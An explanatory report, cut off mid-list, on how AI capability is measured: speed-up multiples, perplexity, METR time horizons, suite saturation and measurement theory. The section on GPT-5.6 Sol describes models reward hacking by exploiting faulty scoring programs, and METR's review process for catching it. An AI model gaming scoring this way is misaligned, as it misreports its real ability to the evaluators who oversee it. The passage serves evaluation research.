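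Anthropic reports progress on a similar problem as a speed-up multiple. Each new Claude model gets the same code for training a small AI model and must make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

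A speed-up multiple has no built-in maximum, but hardware limits it in practice. A 3x speed-up leaves 33% of the original running time, and a 52x speed-up leaves 1.9%. If the unavoidable calculations take 1% of the original time, the speed-up can't exceed 100x, which is less than double 52x.

Anthropic's two figures imply that the speedup doubled every 2.7 months. At that pace it would reach about 1,170x in April 2027, and a program that originally took an hour would finish in about three seconds. Forecasters can't tell whether that is possible without knowing the program's minimum running time, just as they can't reliably extrapolate a pass rate without knowing how many of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

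The multiple also depends on how inefficient the starting code is. For this reason, Anthropic warns against reading much into its absolute size and considers comparisons between models on the same code more informative. A model that speeds up inefficient code by 52x may achieve very little on code that experts have already optimised. In an earlier analysis of the NanoGPT speedrun's history, METR (2026) found that 36 contributors had taken 22 months to reach a 31x speed-up. Opus 4.8 started from near the end of that history and added a further speed-up of about 1.5%.

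For the same reason, 52x doesn't mean that Mythos Preview is 13 times as good as a person who reaches 4x. Speed-ups multiply, so someone who kept gaining 4x every four to eight hours would reach 52x in 11 to 23 hours. In practice, it would probably take longer because the easy gains come first. In the speedrun, the cost for humans to achieve a 1% improvement rose from about $200 in the early records, which mostly applied known techniques, to about $2,500 later.

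A larger multiple also doesn't have to mean greater general ability. In the speed-up task, someone else has chosen the goal and the measure of success. Anthropic also tested judgement in open-ended research, using 129 moments from real sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, compared the researcher's next step with one a model proposed. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. On 127 other moments where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Percentages and multiples aren't directly comparable, but a forecast of the speed-up is of little use for predicting when models will choose research directions as well as people do.

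### Prediction loss

Language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The result is called a base model. Developers then use further training, known as post-training, to turn it into an assistant or a reasoning model. Prediction loss measures how well the base model has learned to predict. For each token in a test text, an evaluator takes the probability q that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

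loss = average of −ln(q)

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values are better. Log-perplexity is another name for the loss.

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published a chart of this measure for its base models since GPT-3.5. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that the measure is likely to remain informative as benchmarks come into and fall out of use. The test text comes from OpenAI's internal code, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the text as a fixed snapshot that OpenAI kept out of training. The table converts Pachocki's figures, assuming that he used natural logarithms.

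| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Geometric mean probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further new capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

Loss changes smoothly because it averages over many tokens and gives partial credit on each. If a model raises the probability of the correct token from 1% to 2%, its loss on that token falls by 0.69, but a pass rate wouldn't change because the model's best guess is still wrong.

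Because of the same property, loss is only loosely related to usable skill. If a task requires 50 correct tokens in a row, a model with a 98% chance of getting each one right succeeds 36% of the time, and a model with a 99% chance succeeds 61% of the time. The loss on those tokens falls by only 0.01, which would be hard to notice in an average over a large text. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could tell in advance which capabilities would appear at which level. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky making the same point. A forecaster could therefore predict next year's loss accurately without knowing what the model will be able to do.

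#### An unknown floor

The loss can't fall to zero, because some of what comes next in any text is unpredictable. Nobody knows how low it can go on OpenAI's code. If the floor is 0.50, the move from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 37% of the avoidable loss, and a further move to 0.69 would remove 27% of what remains. If the floor is 0.65, those figures are 58% and 64%. Whether the next step removes a larger or smaller share than the last one therefore depends on the floor. Pachocki expects progress on the measure to appear slower near the floor, while each small gain represents a larger leap in intelligence.

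#### Dependence on text and tokenizer

Loss figures are comparable only when measured on the same text. The NanoGPT target, a loss of 3.28 on web text, can't be meaningfully compared with a loss of 0.76 on OpenAI's code. Pachocki also warns that GPT-2 and GPT-3 saw so little suitable training data that their loss on code is a poor guide to their general ability.

The average loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. If a model's losses on a document add up to 1,000, the average is 1.00 with a tokenizer that produces 1,000 tokens and 1.11 with one that produces 900. That difference is larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer produces fewer tokens, an uncorrected chart would hide some of the progress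 since GPT-4. Evaluators can avoid the problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead.

#### What post-training adds

Loss also doesn't measure improvements after pretraining. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar values, though they came out almost three years apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 alone. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years apparently came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Pachocki confirms that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity.

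Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this effect for 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity, corrected for differences between tokenizers. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the pace remained after accounting for perplexity (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result barely changed when he measured perplexity on web text instead of code. The 52% may overstate improvement in real ability, because the release date also captures any growing tendency to train models for the benchmarks in the index.

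This matters for a proposal by OpenAI's Pachocki that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no report of another developer agreeing. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for such limits. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that perplexity can't show what an agent will do with access to real systems, and would rather test behaviour in isolated environments.

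If Ivanov's result held for the leading closed models, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress. He doubts that the result would carry over exactly, since developers under a cap would put more effort into post-training. They would also have a reason to make perplexity look worse than it is. In Ivanov's example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, however capable it is otherwise.

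## Keeping room at the top of the scale

A time horizon has no maximum value, but evaluators can measure it only with the tasks they have. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, they need tasks it fails as well as tasks it solves. Once a model solves nearly every task in the suite, evaluators can tell that its horizon is long but can't estimate it precisely.

### Why the upper limit disappears first

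Suppose the longest tasks in a suite are ten that each take people eight hours, and success falls with task length at a slope of 0.6, the value METR assumes when it has only a total score. The number of these tasks a model solves then gives the following estimates of its 50% horizon.

| Solved, of 10 | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 1.5 to 44 hours |
| 8 | 40 hours | 6 to 550 hours |
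| 9 | 101 hours | 10 to 8,000 hours |
| 10 | no finite value | 20 hours to no limit |

The upper limit for nine solved tasks is about four years of full-time work, which is too high to be useful. The lower limit is useful at every score, since even a perfect score is evidence that the horizon is at least 20 hours if the assumed slope is right. METR's actual fit uses tasks of all lengths and also estimates the slope, but it depends on failures in the same way.

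Running the same tasks more often doesn't help much. METR's page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Six more attempts at a task that a model always solves add almost no information, so the evaluator needs more tasks.

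A model's failures also have to be spread over several task families for the confidence interval to have a finite upper end. METR's confidence intervals come from randomly redrawing the task families. If all of a model's failures are in three families, about 5% of the redraws will miss all three and contain no failures. A 95% interval cuts off only the highest 2.5% of results, so its upper end has no finite value. With failures in four families, fewer than 2% of the redraws miss them all, and the upper end can be finite.

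### Three weeks of extra room

METR's first suite reached this point at the end of 2025. In January 2026 METR replaced it with the 228-task Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The table shows how far each model's interval extends above and below the estimate.

| Model | Suite | Horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit ÷ horizon | Horizon ÷ lower limit |
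|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 | 56 minutes | 28 to 94 minutes | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 2.3 hours | 1.1 to 4.7 hours | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.0 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.1 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.1 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 5.5 | 2.4 |

When a suite has enough hard tasks, the interval extends about equally far in both directions, measured as a ratio. As a model approaches the top of the suite, the upper side stretches much more than the lower one. The new tasks restored Opus 4.5's interval to a normal shape. But only three weeks after releasing the new suite, METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart, and that model's interval was more lopsided than the one that had prompted the change. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already calls the expanded suite nearly saturated.

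The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Lee. Lee notes that its horizon was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was released two months earlier. Many people took this as a sign that progress was accelerating. But the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval, five hours, is below GPT-5.2's estimate of about six, and the upper end is 11 times that estimate. Lee concludes that the acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than the interval suggests, because both models attempted the same tasks.

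### The March correction and the 16-hour limit

When failures are scarce, technical choices in the curve fit affect the result more. One of them is regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values. On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization. According to its note on modelling assumptions, the correction lowered estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Of the figures above, only those for Opus 4.6 date from after the correction.

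A small change in slope can produce an effect of this size. If a model solves 90% of one-hour tasks, the curve reaches 50% at 12.7 hours with a slope of 0.6 and at 15.9 hours with a slope of 0.55. If a model solves 50% of one-hour tasks, its horizon is one hour with either slope. Errors in the slope therefore matter most for models whose horizons are much longer than the typical task in the suite.

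On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. The warning applies to every later model tested on the same tasks, even if the chart shows a precise figure.

The 80% horizon stays within the measurable range longer than the 50% horizon does. Naam gives an 80% horizon of four hours for Mythos Preview, and the suite has tasks well above that length. Switching to the 80% horizon gives a forecaster about two more doublings, or eight months if the horizon doubles every four months. But METR calculates both horizons from the same curve, so a lack of failures on the longest tasks also makes the 80% horizon less certain.

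### When the scoring of a few attempts decides the result

METR's June 2026 measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol gave a horizon of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how cheating was scored, and METR doesn't consider these figures robust. Cheating here means reward hacking, or getting a passing score without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program.

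The ten eight-hour tasks show how the same results can produce such different horizons. Suppose a model solves six of them properly, cheats on three and fails one. If the evaluator counts cheating as failure, the model has solved six of ten and its horizon is 13 hours. If the evaluator leaves out the three it cheated on, the model has solved six of seven and its horizon is 63 hours. If the evaluator counts cheating as success, the model has solved nine of ten and its horizon is 101 hours.

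None of these rules is clearly correct. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Leaving the attempt out overstates its ability if models cheat mainly on tasks they can't solve. METR searches the records of each evaluation for cheating with language models and keywords, and several people review the flagged attempts. This checking is one reason an evaluation of about 1,000 attempts takes at least one to two weeks, when running the attempts should take about a day.

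Faulty tasks can distort the result in the other direction. If a model can solve all ten long tasks but one has a broken scoring program, the evaluator records nine successes and a horizon of 101 hours, an apparent limit caused by the broken task. METR removed 15 of its original tasks and revised 53 for version 1.1, usually because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring was wrong.

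### What longer tasks cost

METR mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years, according to its January 2026 note on the limitations of time horizons. If horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of 8 in one year and 64 in two. For models with a 12-hour horizon, the suite would need tasks of about 100 to 770 hours, or roughly two and a half weeks to four and a half months of full-time work.

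Timing three people on each of 30 tasks that take a working month (167 hours) would require about 15,000 hours, six times as much as METR used for its entire original suite, and failed attempts would add to that. Raising the limit from 16 to 167 hours would make room for 3.4 more doublings, or about 14 months of progress at the same pace. The evaluator would spend a good part of those 14 months writing the tasks and waiting for people to finish them.

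Most task lengths at the top of the scale are therefore now estimates, based on what experts think a task would take or on how long someone took to test it. METR had timed people on six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in its first suite, but on only five of the 31 in version 1.1.

METR acknowledges in its note that errors in estimated task length could change the growth rate if they affect only long tasks, a point it credits to Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher. On version 1.1, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, released 32 months later, doubling every 4.9 months. If the long tasks take half as long as METR estimates, and this halves Opus 4.5's horizon but leaves GPT-4's unchanged, the doubling time becomes 5.8 months.

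Designers can't avoid the expense of long tasks by joining short ones together. METR treats 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could divide them up and finish in an hour. In a genuinely long task, later steps depend on earlier ones, as when fixing one bug in a complicated program reveals another.

It is also less clear what the horizon means for very long tasks. All of METR's tasks are self-contained, but most projects that take people months involve working with others. In its note, METR asks whether a system with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. We can't tell from the measurements, because the suite has no tasks in which the model works with a person over several exchanges. The trend could therefore depend on how the suite is extended.

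#### High reliability needs many more tasks

An evaluator could keep the existing tasks and require a higher success rate, but measuring very high rates takes far more tasks. METR estimates in its note that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of solving 300 independent tasks without a failure, so a perfect result on a smaller set would be weak evidence of 99% reliability. With ten bands, the suite would need 3,000 tasks, 13 times as many as version 1.1 has.

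These tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of the tasks in every band are broken, no model can score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon is zero. The same broken tasks have little effect on the 50% horizon as long as the suite contains plenty of valid tasks that the model fails.

### Joining the old scale to the new one

When designers add harder tasks, they need to measure how much of the change in scores comes from the new suite. METR changed its evaluation software at the same time as its tasks, moving from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To separate the two effects, METR tested several models on both sets of tasks with both systems. Three models have results for every step.

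| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

Most of the change came from the tasks. The software also had some effect. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates with Vivaria than with the other system. METR could not have separated these effects if it had compared only the old tasks and software with the new tasks and software.

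The new tasks lowered the horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. No single conversion factor can therefore translate old values into new ones, and a forecaster who combines old values for early models with new values for later ones gets a different growth rate from the one either suite would give on its own.

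| Source of the two values | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from version 1.0 | 5.4 minutes | 138 minutes | 6.2 months |
| GPT-4 from 1.0, GPT-5 from 1.1 | 5.4 minutes | 214 minutes | 5.5 months |
| Both from version 1.1 | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes | 4.9 months |

METR's trends show the same sensitivity. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days with the old suite to 131 with the new one. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 to 89 days. For the trend since 2019, it was 196 days with both suites, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because METR had not tested GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite and used those models' old values in both trends.

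The difference between the two suites' results may not be due to chance, even though the 131-day figure lies within the old suite's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. That interval describes how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of theirs. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It considers the new suite better overall and accepts that the suite measures a slightly different quantity.

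### The November 2026 update

METR published another extension on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new evaluations, which focus on capabilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended tasks, some of which require judgement.

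The new horizons are well above the old limit. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. The same report puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. This is a second-hand account with a rounded figure, so it's too imprecise for ranking models or starting a detailed forecast.

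The reported horizon agrees with the earlier trend. Doubling Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 every 3.6 months gives about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI released Astra. But this is a weak test, because starting from the ends of Opus 4.6's interval gives a range of 19 to 254 hours.

Before the new tasks were available, forecasters extended the scale by converting other measures into horizons. Naam describes an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's internal capability index to put the best available models at 30 to 40 hours, also close to a work week. The conversion extrapolates the relationship between index scores and horizons beyond the lengths at which METR's suite was reliable, so its apparent success doesn't show that it will hold at the next doubling.

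The curve also needs checking when longer tasks are added. A month before the update, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* recommended reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially when suites grow to include longer tasks. These plots can show whether models really do worse as human time increases among the longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues include a set of time-horizon diagnostics in an appendix.

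### Working rules for extending a scale

The shape of the confidence interval is a better warning sign than the highest score, but it leaves little time to respond. On METR's first suite, GPT-5's interval was still symmetrical in August 2025. When METR added Opus 4.5 to its chart in December, the upper limit of that model's interval was 4.4 times its estimate. About four months is probably too short to write, test and time a new set of long tasks, so designers have to start on the next extension while the current suite still works well. They can also count how many unrelated task families still produce failures in the best model. If the number is close to four, the next model's interval may have no finite upper limit.

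A new version should keep many of the old tasks and include models from the whole range of the old scale. Testing only the latest models would have shown METR that horizons went up, but not that GPT-4's went down. Evaluators also have to test old models before developers withdraw them. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models for version 1.1, partly because some were no longer public. It had run o1-preview and an early GPT-4 model on the new tasks with the old software before those models became unavailable. Open-weight models are useful reference points because an evaluator can keep a copy and run it again years later.

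Evaluators should keep publishing the old series for as long as the old suite can still separate new models, and forecast questions should name the version that will settle them. Otherwise, a new suite could change the answer to a question. In January 2026, it would have changed the answer to "Will the doubling time since 2023 fall below 140 days?" from no to yes.

When a model exceeds the suite's reliable range, a lower bound is more defensible than a point estimate. A result of "at least 16 hours" can settle whether any model has reached a 10-hour horizon, but not whether one has reached 40 hours. When fitting a trend, forecasters should treat such a result as censored, meaning that the true value is at or above it. If they enter every later model at exactly 16 hours, the chart will show a plateau even if the models are still improving at the same rate.

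## Testing whether equal steps on the scale mean equal progress

Steady growth on a chart means steady progress only if equal distances on the chart represent equal gains in capability. Anyone who says that AI progress is exponential, speeding up or slowing down relies on this assumption. Saying that one model is better than another requires only a correct ranking.

Suppose five models come out a year apart, and four evaluators score them on different scales.

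| Year | Scale A | Scale B (2 to the power of A) | Scale C (log₂ of A) | Scale D (each step above 3 counts double) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 1.6 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 2.3 | 7 |

All four scales rank the models in the same order. Progress is steady on A, exponential on B and slowing on C, and its pace doubles after year 3 on D. If the data establish only the order of the models, they give no reason to prefer one of these descriptions over the others.

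Measurement theory, the study of what numbers can represent, distinguishes ordinal from interval scales by which conversions preserve their meaning. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that an ordinal scale allows any conversion that keeps the order, while an interval scale allows only a change of unit and zero point, as from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The paper gives a capability score from item response theory as a hypothetical example of an interval scale for AI.

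### The case that benchmarks only rank models

Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026) that no current measure of AI capability has meaningful intervals. If he is right, "How fast is AI progressing?" has no determinate answer. He separates the inference from a score to the skill a test measures from the inference from that skill to what the reader cares about. Rankings can still be correct when both inferences are imprecise. Someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better.

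Item response theory turns scores into abilities, but the size of each interval on the ability scale depends on the assumed curve. On a logistic curve, going from 50% to 88% and going from 88% to 98% are almost equal steps, of 2.0 and 1.9 units. On a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the first step is almost four times as large as the second. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the ECI, assumed that scores rise roughly linearly with capability between those limits, and chose the logistic curve as a smooth approximation. They also tried the straight line, and Lewis points out that the two fit the data almost equally well, with R² values of 0.864 and 0.868.

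Lewis considers the choice of curve a relatively minor problem, because it mostly affects the gaps between similar models. He is more concerned about the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, differing only in position and slope. Without this assumption, researchers can't distinguish improvements in AI from changes in the tests. If new benchmarks each cover a narrower range of ability, for instance, scores could keep rising at the same pace while real progress slows. Mokken scaling, an alternative method, assumes only that better models score higher, but it can only rank them.

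A stricter method, the Rasch model, gives all questions the same slope, so one unit of ability adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on every question. The ECI doesn't have this property because its benchmarks have different slopes. A ten-point increase in the index multiplies the odds of success by 2.2 on WeirdML (slope 0.08) and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21). Lewis objects that even with equal slopes, the units would measure success at answering questions, which may not be proportional to skill at the work the questions represent. Chess ratings mostly avoid this difficulty because being good at chess is almost the same as winning.

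Education researchers face a similar problem when they join tests for different school years into one scale, a practice called vertical scaling. Depending on the method, pupils' growth appears to speed up or slow down with age, and there is little evidence to decide between the methods. The ECI also has much less data than human tests. Lewis counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 models.

#### Hours as a measure of capability

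Hours have a true zero, but treating them as units of capability leads to strange conclusions. Lewis gives 50% horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, a difference of 426 minutes. (METR's January figure for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes; the March correction probably explains the discrepancy.) If capability were proportional to hours, this single update would have added more than all previous AI research combined. The same problem arises with any quantity that doubles every six months, because its growth over the latest seven months exceeds all its earlier growth.

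Lewis suggests that human working time rises exponentially with difficulty. A child who hasn't memorised the multiplication tables takes many times as long as an adult to answer 7 × 8, but few people would conclude that the adult is many times as good at maths. On this view, the logarithm of the horizon is closer to capability than the horizon is, and the exponential growth reflects how people work as well as how AI improves. He regards this as a matter of interpretation, since the same numbers fit both readings.

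### Three replies

One reply is that some units mean something outside the test. An earlier essay, *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, makes much the same criticism of benchmarks that combine miscellaneous tasks, but objects less to quantities such as time horizons and agents' profits. The claim that a time horizon has doubled is about hours of human work, so it can be true or false regardless of what capability is. A forecaster can therefore predict when the horizon will reach 100 hours without deciding whether that represents twice the capability of a 50-hour horizon. This reply supports forecasting the metric, but not claiming that AI has become twice as capable when the metric doubles.

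Another reply is that different scales agree. A commenter on Lewis's post compares the correlation between the ECI and time horizons to the way people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. The correlation is good evidence that both scales capture something general, but it can't show which of them is proportional to capability. The relationship Ho and colleagues found is between the ECI and the logarithm of the horizon, so a steady rise in the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. Lewis contrasts this with early thermometers. Mercury and alcohol both expand almost linearly with temperature, so their readings differed only slightly, and scientists could refine the scale by comparing them.

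Both measures also show faster progress from 2024, but Lewis suggests their agreement may come from a shared artefact rather than a real acceleration. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, and many test the kind of reasoning that newer models are built for. METR's suite has a similar change, from one-step tasks to longer ones. Small gains on single steps compound over a long task, so steady improvement could look like an acceleration once the long tasks start to determine the score. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since a real acceleration would fit the same data.

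More data might help separate artefacts from progress. A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argues that if progress is linear, the ECI is more likely than the logarithm of the time horizon to show it, because the index draws on more varied tests. But benchmarks can share a bias. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* suggests that 20 benchmarks with the same trend may provide only about three independent pieces of evidence.

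The third reply is that a metric can predict well without being a true measure of capability. In the discussion of *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay critical of METR's metric, one commenter compares time horizons to scaling laws, the regular relationships between training compute and prediction loss, which proved useful before anyone had a full theory of them. This reply is the most practical because a forecaster can check it by making predictions and waiting. A good fit to past data isn't enough, though. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds four curves that fit METR's data equally well but give very different forecasts.

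If Lewis is right, forecasts of measured quantities therefore remain valid, but claims about the speed of AI progress in general are much weaker. He accepts that people can roughly compare some intervals, and that capability is surely closer to linear in the ECI than in the ECI raised to the 250th power. For broad questions about AI, he prefers economic indicators, which he considers the least bad summary available.

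### Replacing the straight line with a curve

METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Data can settle whether this is true, though not Lewis's broader doubts about what capability means. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the assumption in October 2026 in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's public results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks.

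Their starting point is a version of METR's formula in which every AI model has the same slope β. METR's staff had already found that this version predicts results better than a separate slope for each AI model, so Nguyen and Fithian used it as the baseline to beat. Their Model 1 replaces the straight line in log₂(t) with a curve f:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂(t))

Here p is the chance of success, α is the AI model's ability and t is the human time. The curve is a monotone spline, which is made of smoothly joined polynomial pieces and never falls. It can be steep or flat wherever the data require. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) had suggested splines, but they didn't beat the baseline when METR tried them. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because METR gave each AI model its own spline. With a shared curve, the results of all 26 models contribute to one estimate of how difficulty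 depends on human time.

Model 2 also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty:

difficulty = f(log₂(t)) + family effect + task effect

The family effect makes related tasks harder or easier together, and the task effect covers difficulty specific to one task. Model 2 also accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts at the same task to end the same way. Under the baseline, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%, so repeated attempts provide much less information than they would under the baseline.

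#### Testing the predictions on unseen tasks

A flexible curve always fits the data it was built from at least as well as a straight line does, so Nguyen and Fithian tested their statistical models on tasks left out of the fit. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and predicted the results on the fifth, then repeated this until every group had been left out once. They kept each family within one group so that a model could not use results on one crossword to predict results on another.

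Nguyen and Fithian used four scores. The log score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, while the Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counted as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The other two apply to the horizons themselves. The score for a 50% horizon penalizes failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer tasks equally. The score for an 80% horizon penalizes a failure on a shorter task four times as much as a success on a longer one. They calculated each score with three weightings (every task equal, every family equal, and METR's compromise between them), which gives 12 results.

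Models 1 and 2 both beat the baseline on all 12 scores, but this is weaker evidence than 12 separate experiments would be, because every score uses the same attempts. For most individual AI models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For today's strongest AI models, all three curves nearly coincide, so the new method hardly changes their horizons.

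#### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Between those lengths, tasks that take people longer are barely harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

As a made-up example, suppose difficulty rises by 0.2 units per doubling of human time inside the flat stretch and by 1 unit per doubling elsewhere. A tenfold increase in time is 3.3 doublings, so going from 3 to 30 minutes, inside the flat stretch, takes 0.7 units of ability, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes 3.3. A gain of half a unit would raise a 4-minute horizon to 23 minutes but a one-hour horizon only to 85 minutes.

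The flat stretch moved some horizons outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. METR had considered such a shift relatively unlikely in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) if a task's difficulty for AI was allowed to differ from the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian's paper doesn't establish why the stretch is flat. One possible cause is the time people spend reading instructions and working out how to submit answers, which METR found to be a large share of the total on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes. Recorded time would then be a poor measure of how hard the task itself is.

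### Abilities labelled in minutes

Models 1 and 2 also estimate each AI model's ability α directly, without converting it into time. When Nguyen and Fithian stretched and shifted Model 2's abilities to fit METR's logarithmic chart, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and visibly more closely than Model 2's own horizons did.

This happens because an AI model's ability depends on its results on all the tasks, while the flat stretch affects only some of them. METR's straight line doesn't bend there, so its published figures keep the spacing between abilities, but the minutes on the axis are less accurate. Nguyen and Fithian argue that if the relationship is curved, the plotted values shouldn't be called time horizons, though they remain useful as measures of ability.

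A forecaster can therefore read METR's logarithmic chart as an ability scale with approximate time labels. With a slope of 0.6, each doubling of the published horizon multiplies the odds of success on every task by about 1.8. An AI model that solves a task half the time would solve it 65% of the time after one doubling and 77% after two. Equal steps on this scale have the same meaning if the shared-slope model is right. However, Model 2's horizons are better for predicting when AI will solve half of all 20-minute tasks.

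The close match shows that METR's figures are robust to one change in the model, but it doesn't answer Lewis or show that log-odds are the right unit for capability. Both sets of figures come from the same attempts and assume a logistic curve, and Nguyen and Fithian chose the conversion's two constants to make the match as close as possible. The match also doesn't test the exponential trend, since the fits don't use release dates and the paper doesn't dispute the growth.

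### Anchoring an ability scale

Nguyen and Fithian treat the time horizon as one case of a general method, which they call capability anchoring. The Lexile Framework, which measures reading comprehension, is an earlier example of tying an abstract ability to an outside quantity. A designer needs a set of tasks that many AI models have attempted, and an annotation for each task, such as human time. The method then has three steps:

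1. Estimate the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI model together, for instance with item response theory.
2. Fit a curve that predicts difficulty from the annotation.
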